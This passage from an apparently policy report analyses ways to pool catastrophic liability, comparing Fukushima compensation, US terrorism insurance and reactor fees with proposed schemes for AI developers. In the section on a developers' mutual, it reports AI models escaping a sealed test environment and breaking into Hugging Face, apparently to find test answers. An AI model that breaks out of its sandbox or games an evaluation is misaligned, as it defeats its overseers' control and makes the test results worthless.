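How much customers pay is harder to say. For most of the 2010s, the operators' general contributions came to ¥163 billion a year, of which TEPCO paid about ¥57 billion and the other nuclear companies ¥106 billion. At that rate, repaying the grants from general contributions alone would take about 70 years. Companies could include these contributions in the costs covered by their regulated electricity prices. TEPCO also owes a special contribution, which depends on its finances and which it may not add to those prices.

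The other operators had not caused the accident and, unlike American reactor owners, had not agreed beforehand to pay for one another's accidents. A company in Kyushu could fairly object that the government had changed the rules after the loss, and that the company had no chance to inspect TEPCO's sea wall or to decide whether to run reactors on those terms.

One reply, based on McCarthy's argument, is that every operator had imposed a risk for decades without paying for it, and the companies that had no accident were lucky, like the driver Fortune. In return for paying, they would also get the NDF's help after any future accident.

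Japanese reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years by 2011. Dividing the compensation so far by that figure gives a very rough estimate of what the companies should have been paying, about ¥7.8 billion per reactor-year. The other companies' ¥106 billion a year, spread over the 37 reactors they had before the accident, comes to about ¥2.9 billion per reactor. A rate based on one accident could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but this one doesn't suggest that these companies are paying too much in total.

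Their complaint about how the government divided the bill is stronger. The contributions broadly followed the size of each company's nuclear business, so building high sea walls did not reduce what an operator owed. Companies also had to pay while many of their reactors stood idle and earned nothing for years after the accident.

Since 2020 the government has also been collecting ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years through the charge for using the electricity grid. It argued that operators should have been building up a compensation fund since the 1960s, and that their customers had paid too little for electricity. But households that buy only solar power now pay this charge too, and so will people born after the accident. As with the American tax for abandoned waste sites, the link between the payer and the risk is weak. The general contribution is easier to defend because it falls on companies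 that created a similar risk and could still create it.

### Terrorism insurance in the United States

Japan worked out how to recover its money only after the accident, whereas the United States has done so in advance for terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers normally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $60 billion in current dollars, and they then withdrew the cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to share their losses without charging them a premium.

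According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), insurers pay their customers' claims first after an attack. The Treasury shares the cost only if it certifies the attack as terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of damage, and if insured losses from terrorism exceed $200 million that year. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the kinds of insurance in the programme, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for more.

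Afterwards the Treasury must recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders throughout the country. The calculation uses an amount called the industry retention, which for 2025 was about $53.3 billion or the total insured loss, whichever was smaller:

mandatory surcharges = 140% × (industry retention − losses the insurers bore themselves)

The table applies these rules to three attacks, assuming that the insurers involved have deductibles of $10 billion in all.

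| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Government pays | Mandatory surcharges | Government's net cost | Loss nobody has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $16 billion | $24 billion | $33.6 billion | A gain of $9.6 billion | None |
| $90 billion | $26 billion | $64 billion | $38.2 billion | $25.8 billion | None |
| $150 billion | $28 billion | $72 billion | $35.4 billion | $36.6 billion | $50 billion |

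The government would make a profit on the smallest of these attacks and a large loss on the other two. The Treasury may choose to recover the rest with a further surcharge of up to 3% of premiums a year. Premiums for the eligible kinds of insurance were $314.1 billion in 2024, so the surcharge could raise about $9.4 billion a year. At that rate, clearing the $25.8 billion would take almost three years. After the $150 billion attack, the businesses that suffered the insured loss would bear a third of it themselves.

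The retention matters more to taxpayers than the deductible does. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives the example of a $50 billion loss under the 2014 rules. Raising the retention from $27.5 billion to $35 billion would have cut the government's final cost from $23 billion to $15 billion. To save a similar amount through the deductible, Congress would have had to raise it from 20% of premiums to more than 35%.

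The surcharge gives policyholders almost no reason to protect themselves. A bakery in Nebraska would pay it after an attack on New York, and an office tower with good security would pay the same rate as a similar one without. The Treasury may vary the surcharge by region and type of insurance, but this falls far short of charging each building for its risk. Insurers have more reason to care about the risk, since they bear the deductible and then 20 cents of each further dollar of losses. They can also charge for terrorism cover, and the Treasury estimates that they collected $68.3 billion for it between 2003 and 2023.

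The people who pay the surcharge are potential victims of terrorism, and the terrorists who create the risk pay nothing. McCarthy's argument therefore doesn't support the surcharge, which is better understood as a way for businesses to share a common danger. Charging the bakery is reasonable if it benefits from operating in a country where banks will still lend to office tower developers.

This arrangement is untested, because the Treasury has never certified an attack. The programme might also not cover some of the worst attacks. Many private policies effectively exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and the government shares only what an insurer owes. A cyberattack might not count as terrorism if the attackers wanted only money or the damaged servers were abroad. Naamane suggests that any separate federal scheme for cyberattacks could charge a fee in advance, and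 mentions a proposal to help only those who meet security requirements. Either measure would improve safety more than a uniform surcharge.

Congress meant the programme to last three years but has extended it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. On 28 September 2026 the Senate voted unanimously to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had passed its own seven-year extension in June. The two versions differ on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes 2026), so the chambers still had to agree on one text. The House committee's version would raise the minimum damage for certification to $10 million from 2029.

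### A fee for the size of the reactor

American reactor owners did pay in advance for the government's promise of up to $500 million under the original Price-Anderson Act. The standard fee was $30 a year for each megawatt of thermal power:

annual fee = thermal power in megawatts × $30

The owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore paid a fee of $90,000 a year. This fee would have matched the government's expected cost if the reactor had about a 1 in 5,600 chance each year of an accident that used up the whole $500 million. Nobody knew the actual chance, and the fee did not depend on it.

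The fee rewarded only a smaller reactor, as Trout complained. An owner would have saved $9,000 a year by reducing the design by 300 megawatts, but nothing by halving the chance of a meltdown with better pumps and training, even though that was worth $45,000 a year to the government at the break-even probability. The fee also ignored whether the plant was near a city, which the formula for a small reactor's required insurance takes into account.

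The formula made some sense because a larger reactor contains more radioactive material, so power is a crude measure of how much harm an accident could do. The formula was also cheap to administer and left owners nothing to dispute. In the 1950s neither the government nor the insurers had enough experience to rank reactors by their chance of an accident, and a fee based on guesses might have been no fairer. Lack of experience became a weaker excuse as inspectors learned more about individual plants.

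### What each backstop leaves in place

| | Fukushima | US terrorism programme | Early US reactor indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays victims at first | The government, through the NDF and TEPCO | Insurers, which the government partly reimburses | Insurers, then the government |
| Who bears the cost | TEPCO, other operators, electricity customers and taxpayers | Insurers, commercial policyholders and perhaps taxpayers | Reactor owners through fees, and taxpayers for any shortfall |
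| When the industry pays for the government's help | Mostly after the accident, over decades | After the attack, over several years | Every year, with or without an accident |
| Remaining financial reason for care | The operator can lose most of its shareholders' money | Insurers bear a deductible and a fifth of further losses | A smaller reactor costs less |

The reactor fee was charged early enough to influence owners, but it wasn't based on their assessed risk. The two schemes that collect afterwards can recover a known sum, but they spread it so widely that no payer can do much to reduce it. A government could combine these advantages by charging each firm in advance according to its assessed risk, then recovering any shortfall from the industry. Trout proposes such a risk-based fee for AI developers.

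All three arrangements also depend on a state and an economy that still work after the event. Japan could borrow the money for Fukushima because the compensation, spread over 15 years, came to little more than 2% of the country's annual output. A disaster 50 times as expensive would have cost more than a year's output, and the companies and customers meant to repay the loan would have been among the victims. Similarly, the American government can collect its surcharge only from businesses that still buy insurance. If an attack closed half of them, a 3% surcharge would raise half as much, just when the government had the most to recover. The reactor fee is the only charge the government would already have collected, but the indemnity it paid for would be worthless if no Treasury survived to pay it.

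## Proposals to pool catastrophic risk among AI developers

An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down part of the power grid might cost $20 billion. A loss of that size would bankrupt many companies, but the courts would still be open and the Treasury could still borrow. Since 2024, several writers have proposed ways to pay for such losses, mostly by adapting the nuclear and terrorism schemes to AI developers. The proposals differ mainly in whose money would compensate victims and whether anyone would set it aside in advance.

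### Strict liability without a fund

One proposal would collect no money in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in July. Developers of the most powerful AI models would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12-month period. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, which is hard for anyone outside the company. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that reached the same capability with less computation would not be covered.

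If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover the whole loss from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each had caused. This helps victims when one of those companies is bankrupt. Competitors who had no part in the model would owe nothing, and the summary mentions neither insurance nor a fund. A developer with $10 billion that alone caused $20 billion of damage could therefore pay at most half.

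In Shavell's terms, the model bill raises the chance that a victim sues and wins but does not change the limit set by the developer's assets. That may be enough to deal with a $20 billion accident if the developer owns $200 billion. The bill would also change who pays in practice, because it bars liability waivers and voids contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims.

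### A liability cap with compulsory insurance

Like the model bill, Trout's 2024 proposal makes the developer strictly liable. It adds a cap on liability, compulsory insurance and liability channelling, which means that victims could claim only from the developer. The trigger is what he calls a Critical AI Occurrence, an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law might define it by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

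Channelling liability to one party matters to insurers because they then know which policy will have to pay. If a victim could sue the developer, the cloud provider and the customer, an insurer that covered all three might face the same loss three times. When only one party is liable, the insurer can commit more money to that party's policy.

Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. That is a weak argument for a cap if the projects saved by the cap are worth less than their expected harm.

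The insurance would be far smaller than the cap. In his 2025 article, Trout suggests that each of the few leading developers should carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. After talking to insurers, he concluded that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, if anyone would sell one. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

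If the law required insurance that nobody sold, developers would have to stop work, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. He proposes that policymakers encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they do not. In such an association, the government makes insurers share a risk that none of them would take alone. Trout expects the association to charge higher premiums than a mutual, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

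He also argues that a single insurer needs strict liability to work well. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low, and might even oppose research that showed how to do better. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm whatever the industry's standards were.

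### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) argues for a mutual in which developers would put their own money at risk. The mutual would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool spending on safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits do this badly because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

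*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, took as its model the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. According to Trout's 2025 article, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involved mutuals, whose members know the business and have a reason to watch one another. Some of those members may have been unusually careful before they joined, so the record probably slightly overstates how much mutuals improve safety.

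A mutual can pay claims only from its members' money and whatever reinsurance it can buy. Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover. If the mutual prepares for one full claim, each member must contribute $400 million. If two members make full claims in the same year, the mutual is $2 billion short unless it can call on its members for more.

If AI developers formed a mutual insurer, their review of each other's safety might be worth more than the payouts. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models in a sealed environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The break-in did little damage, so a catastrophe policy would have paid almost nothing. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. A mutual could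 require members to share such logs as a condition of cover and let engineers from the other developers study them.

The proposers have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC insures AI agents, and Fortune (2025) reports Kvist's view that systems that pass AIUC's audit could get better terms. According to Insurance Journal, Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. VentureBeat reports that AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. The developers would own the mutual, so AIUC would not collect the premiums, but AIUC could sell its expertise to the mutual. A note in Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) states that he finished the underlying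 research before he joined the company.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply the money instead by buying catastrophe bonds. They would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, January 2026) proposes that AI developers use them too.

The developer sets up a separate company, which sells catastrophe bonds to investors and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no disaster covered by the bonds occurs before they mature, the investors get their money back. If one does, the company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Because the money is raised in advance, victims do not have to rely on the developer or its competitors to find it later.

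The coupon has to exceed the loss that investors expect, because they want to be paid for taking an uncertain risk. If e is the expected annual loss as a share of the cover, and m is the multiple of it that investors demand on top, then

yearly cost = e + m × e

cover = total yearly payments / (e + m × e)

In the AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a yearly cost of 10% to 14% of the cover. They suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million would buy $357 million of cover at 14% (they round it to $350 million) or $500 million at 10%. Nobody knows the true expected loss, and the amount of cover depends heavily on it.

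| Expected annual loss | Yearly cost as a share of cover | Cover that $50 million a year buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | $143 million to $200 million |

At 2%, the five developers together could cover at most half of the $1 billion in property damage that the Future of Life Institute's bill counts as a catastrophe. If each sponsored its own bond instead of sharing one, only $71 million to $100 million would be available for a single accident. Covering the full $1 billion would cost $100 million to $140 million a year. Reti and Weil present their figure as a starting point and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $5 billion of cover would cost the developers $500 million to $700 million a year.

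The bond also needs a trigger, the event that makes investors pay. Investors could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but might take years. They could pay when the industry's total AI losses exceed a set amount, which avoids arguments over whose model was responsible but gives each developer less reason to be careful. Or they could pay as soon as something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission.

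That last kind of trigger is quick, but it could easily lead to payment for the wrong events. Depending on how the contract defined resources, the bond might have paid out after the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage, yet it might pay nothing after an attack with a biological weapon that an AI had helped design. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability. This would prevent payment for harmless events, but victims would have to wait for the court, and the bond would still not cover any disaster its designers had not thought of.

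Reti and Weil would reward safety by adding a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. If a bad score doubled a $10 million coupon, the developer would pay another $10 million a year. They say leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the surcharge would have little effect until the bonds were much larger.

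The score also has to be unbiased. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay the organisations that verify their safety. He points out that car insurers want the crash-test ratings they fund to be accurate because they pay the claims. Bond investors would have a similar motive to reject a score that made a developer look safer than it was.

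Investors may dislike AI bonds because an AI disaster large enough to wipe out the bond would probably also lower the price of AI companies' shares, which many of the same investors own. Hurricane bonds do not have this problem. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset the risk by betting against technology shares, but the cost of this hedge would tend to raise the coupon.

### A federal layer above the industry's money

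In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next part up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. These figures come from a July 2026 report by 37 authors, including staff of AIUC, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a backstop, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds as possible ways to cover the most extreme risks. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) also proposed three layers, but its industry pool would pay for frequent, smaller losses.

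Allen wants the law to define the trigger in advance: which kinds of model failure count, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies the event. He bases his warning on the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled only in January 2024. An AI backstop could lead to the same dispute. If foreign agents used an American model to shut down a port, the developer might call it an act of war while the port's owners called it a failure of the model's safeguards.

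He would first create a database of AI incidents, because Congress needs to know what losses to expect before it can sensibly set the size of the layers. He also argues that if private insurance develops well enough, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing. The government would then spend nothing, but its promise would still be worth something to developers and their insurers, as the liability cap is to reactor owners, and it could encourage them to take larger risks. His recommendation does not include a fee for the backstop. Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the research. The paper also recommends licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems, an idea that Fathom developed.

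### Asking insurers to estimate disasters in advance

All of these schemes need an estimate of losses that nobody has yet seen. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed in August that the government produce one by copying an exercise used in the terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. Insurers receive the crash coordinates and an assumed recovery time for the cloud service, and they estimate how much of the loss they and the government would each bear.

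Insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they collect less than $10 million in premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance. More than 700 took part that year, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. One scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced an estimate of over $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would probably be cheap.

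The exercise builds on an argument in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) that analysts tend to infer future risks from past experience and so leave out disasters that have never happened. Writing out a scenario can also suggest precautions, even if the estimate of the scenario's cost is poor.

In this exercise, insurers estimate the size of the loss, H, but a premium also depends on its probability, p. If the loss were $240 billion and experts put its annual chance anywhere between 0.1% and 2%, the expected harm would range from $240 million to $4.8 billion a year. The exercise would therefore be more useful for deciding the size of a pool than what to charge. The Treasury would also have to ask about total damage as well as insured damage, because many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies and could truthfully answer that the disaster would cost them nothing.

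### Five developers and 95 reactors

The American nuclear pool can raise about $15 billion through retrospective premiums because it collects up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same amount, about 19 times the maximum per reactor. Each developer's share would be twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Spread over seven years, as the nuclear premiums are, it would come to about $430 million a year.

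Google and Meta could pay this out of their profits. A developer that depends on investors might have to raise the money just after an AI disaster had frightened them away. If one of the five could not pay, the pool would shrink by a fifth, to $12 billion. The nuclear pool would shrink by as much only if it lost the contributions for 19 reactors.

Having few members improves their incentives. The owner of a single reactor bears about 1% of each extra dollar the nuclear pool pays, while each of five equal developers would bear 20%. A developer that cut the pool's expected losses by $100 million would keep $20 million of the saving, and it would have only four other companies to monitor.

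The table compares the designs for a developer that has $10 billion in assets and causes $20 billion of damage. It assumes five equal developers and an industry pool of $20 billion. It also assumes that under the federal design, as in nuclear law, the developer owes nothing beyond its own layer and its share of the pool.

| Design | Victims receive | Responsible developer pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
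| Future of Life Institute's bill | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance of $2 billion, from a mutual or other insurers | $12 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Catastrophe bond of $500 million | $10.5 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $500 million of private cover, then the industry pool | $20 billion | $4.4 billion | $15.6 billion |

Only the industry pool pays the victims in full, and it costs the responsible developer less than half as much as the other designs. At these limits, the insurance and the bond would do little to compensate victims, so their value would depend on whether insurers and investors made the accident less likely. Congress could get more from the pool by letting it pay the victims first and then recover what it could from the developer's remaining assets.

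A further difference from nuclear power, according to CSIS, is that a reactor accident happens in one place, while thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model. A single fault could harm all of them at once, and several developers could face claims together if they had used the same flawed technique. If three of the five developers could not pay, the other two could contribute only $6 billion. A bond would be safer because investors pay in the money beforehand, but $15 billion of bonds would cost $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year at Reti and Weil's prices.

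### Rivals as inspectors

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman (2025) argues that shared liability would give AI companies a reason to monitor one another. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, since each would benefit from its competitors' precautions. Friedman also notes that large American law firms have formed mutual insurers despite competing for clients.

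Competition between AI developers may be too strong for risk pooling to deter early releases. Suppose that releasing a model early raises a developer's chance of winning a $500 billion market by one percentage point, a gain worth $5 billion, but also raises the chance of a $15 billion accident by one percentage point. Expected harm rises by $150 million, of which the developer bears a fifth, or $30 million. Even charging the developer the full $150 million would not deter the release. Society gains far less than $5 billion from it, because most of the developer's gain would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

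A developer might also win customers from a rival that had an accident, whereas most American utilities had little chance of winning one another's household customers when INPO began its inspections. Friedman would divide the excess according to riskiness, perhaps measured by computing power and revenue. Like the old reactor fee, this formula would mainly reflect size and would not reward better safeguards.

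A mutual would therefore have to control developers mostly through inspections and the threat to withdraw cover. If the law required that cover, an insurer owned by a developer's competitors could put it out of business by refusing to insure it. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or exclude a rival. It exempts much of the insurance business where states regulate it, but the exemption does not apply to boycotts. An agreement among members to delay their most powerful models could also lead to a lawsuit, even if their concern about safety was sincere.

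Congress could reduce these problems by authorising the mutual, giving it independent inspectors and letting a developer appeal against a refusal. Trout (2024) suggests regulating premiums to prevent a monopoly from overcharging, and notes that the utilities' mutual, NEIL, competes with ANI for some kinds of cover. A second insurer would give a rejected developer an alternative, though it might also accept developers that the mutual had good reason to reject.

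### Models outside the pool

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. An insurer can inspect the model before release but cannot watch what people do with it afterwards, and the developer cannot recall it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from altered versions of it, for five years after release. An insurer that agreed to cover those five years would have to set its price without knowing who would use the model. A policy the insurer could cancel after one year would be easier to price but might leave later victims without cover.

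Foreign developers are even harder to include. A law could require them to carry insurance before selling access to American customers, much as tankers must be insured to use oil terminals. But Americans could still download a model whose developer had no insurance. Requiring American developers to pay for harm from a Chinese model would subsidise a competitor, but without their payments the victims might get nothing.

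The oil funds solved a similar problem by charging companies that receive oil, which let the funds pay for spills from ships with no known owner. The equivalent for AI might be a levy on businesses that use it or on the computing power they rent. The levy could pay to compensate people harmed by a model nobody could trace, but like the levies on oil, it would give the model's developer no reason to be careful.

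### Progress by December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have enacted any of these proposals or set up a developers' mutual. CSIS treats the backstop as something Congress still has to design. Specialist AI insurers limit cover to between $25 million and $50 million per business customer, at most a fortieth of the policy that Trout would require from a leading developer.

Governments have done more to gather information about AI safety than to pool risk. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These measures could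 give insurers some of the evidence they need to set premiums.

China has gone further towards collective funding, though mainly to speed up the use of new technology. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority industries, including AI. The main state-controlled insurer has begun to sell cover for generative AI, but it is for claims over intellectual property, people's likenesses and damaged reputations rather than catastrophic harm.

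## Charges for AI harms that no fund could repay

If an AI disaster left nobody alive to claim, a catastrophe bond or a developers' mutual would be useless. A charge could then only deter developers or pay for research that made the disaster less likely. Trout would charge developers before they train a model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would charge them after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

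### A fee for each training run

In 2024, Trout proposed a compulsory indemnity programme, in which the government promises to pay for losses too large for private insurers. A developer planning a training run above a legal threshold of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a fee for that run. Every year the government would survey AI experts, including the developers, and set fees according to the risks they reported. It would pay respondents using a scoring method meant to reward honesty. It would spend the fees on safety research.

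Suppose the surveyed experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. The fee would be $100 million. If the developer added safeguards that persuaded the experts the chance had halved, it would save $50 million. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster might collect something from the indemnity, but extinction would leave no one to compensate, so in that case the fee would only be a tax on risk.

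Trout includes developers in the survey because they know things about their models that outsiders do not, though they also have the most to gain from understating the danger. Forecasters usually have a reason to be accurate because someone checks their forecasts and pays them accordingly, but no one could do this after human extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that will pay an adviser at the end of the quarter for estimating its chance of bankruptcy. The adviser does best to report a chance of zero, because the firm will pay only if it survives. An expert estimating the chance of extinction has the same incentive, because they too can be paid only if it does not happen.

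### Scoring answers that nobody can check

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the MIT economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, pays people by comparing their answers with one another. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the group will pick each one. The scoring rule, as Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, set it out, is

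score for an answer = log(actual share who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the group predicted. Respondents also earn a second score for how accurate their predictions are.

For example, the government asks 100 experts whether a planned training run has more than a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Forty say yes and 60 say no. Those who say yes predict that 50% of the group will say yes, while those who say no predict 20%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 28.9%, so "yes" scores log(0.40/0.289), or 0.33, using natural logarithms. By the same method, "no" scores −0.10.

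The experts who said no did worse, but they had no reason to expect that. The first two rows of the table show the scores each type of expert would calculate beforehand, if they knew what both types were likely to predict.

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by an expert who believes "yes" | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| Expected by an expert who believes "no" | −0.18 | +0.09 |
| Actual result | +0.33 | −0.10 |

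Each expert expects to score more by telling the truth, because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the run is dangerous expects more people to agree than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

Yearly surveys could weaken this incentive. If everyone had read last year's results and correctly predicted a 40–60 split, both answers would score log(1), which is zero, so honesty would earn nothing extra. The theory also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start from very different beliefs, and the long public argument about AI suggests that AI experts do too.

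The most serious difficulty is that developers care about the fee as well as the score. Suppose the government averages the 100 answers, and one developer privately puts the chance of a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in a million. The average falls by about 1 in 100,000, which cuts the developer's fee by about $10 million. To deter that lie, the truth serum would have to penalise it by more than the developer saves. Lehmann points out that mechanisms designed for people who care only about their pay need to be different for respondents with a stake in the decision.

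Developers could also collude. If five of them gave the same false answer, each would save about $50 million. If the government ignored a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, the other four false answers would still save the developer $40 million. The government could use the median answer, which five people out of 100 can hardly change, or give more weight to experts with no ties to the industry. But independent experts would know less about unreleased models, so these safeguards would lose some of the private information that Trout wants to collect.

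### Whether truth serums work

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of them. One group heard that the truth serum rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would each earn $25. In the control group, a random third received $25 each. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The truth serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group, even when paid for each claim. The two groups recognised about the same number of real items.

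In a later experiment on donations, people who had to give up the money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. Under the truth serum, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Another team found a smaller effect in a 2010 study that Lehmann reviews. In that study, 40% of students voted for a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

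Lehmann doubts that these results show much about the scoring rule. The researchers usually told participants that honesty would pay, without explaining why, and this assurance alone may have made people more honest. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no such assurance and saw only their scores. They claimed fewer invented items as they went along, which Lehmann regards as weak evidence that the scoring itself works. A related method did worse in a 2014 experiment. Participants who played repeatedly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people who received a flat fee were more truthful.

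The most encouraging test for Trout's purpose is a 2021 study in which 1,284 people made forecasts under different payment schemes. Those whose pay depended on matching a skilled team's predictions were almost as accurate as those whose pay depended on the actual outcome, and both groups did better than people paid a flat fee. But the skilled forecasters had earned their pay by predicting real outcomes, and a survey about extinction would have no such group to serve as a standard.

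Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them in policy yet. The experiments also offered only small rewards for lying. In the first experiment, someone who claimed to recognise every invented item would have earned an extra $2.40, which is little evidence of whether a company would lie to save $10 million.

### Matching developers' contributions to research

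Trout would spend the fees through quadratic funding, a method of deciding how much public money to add to private contributions. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. If contributor i gives cᵢ to a project, the project receives

total funding = (Σ √cᵢ)²

The public match is the difference between this total and what the contributors gave. If five developers each give $1 million to a project on detecting deception by AI models, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million, of which $20 million is public money. If one developer gives $5 million and the others give nothing, the project receives $5 million and no match. The government so adds the most money to research that several developers want.

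Suppose five developers benefit equally from a discovery. Each gets 20 cents of every dollar of benefit, so a developer deciding alone would spend too little. When all five contribute equally, the method corrects this by raising the project's total by about $5 for each extra dollar from one developer. A fifth of the benefit from $5 of research equals the whole benefit from $1, so each developer has a reason to keep contributing until another dollar of research would bring the group less than a dollar of benefit.

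That calculation counts only benefits to the contributors, and most of the people safety research protects would not contribute. The fees can narrow this gap by giving developers a reason to pay for safety that their customers would never notice. If research makes training runs safer and the experts recognise it, every developer's fee falls.

Experience with quadratic funding comes mainly from Gitcoin, a platform that has used it since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars, largely to open-source software. Some users opened many accounts, because five small contributions attract a larger match than one large contribution of the same total. Gitcoin responded with identity checks and smaller matches for groups of donors who gave to the same projects. Gitcoin has shown that an organisation can run the method for years, but not that the money went to the best projects, because nobody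 can observe the ideal division.

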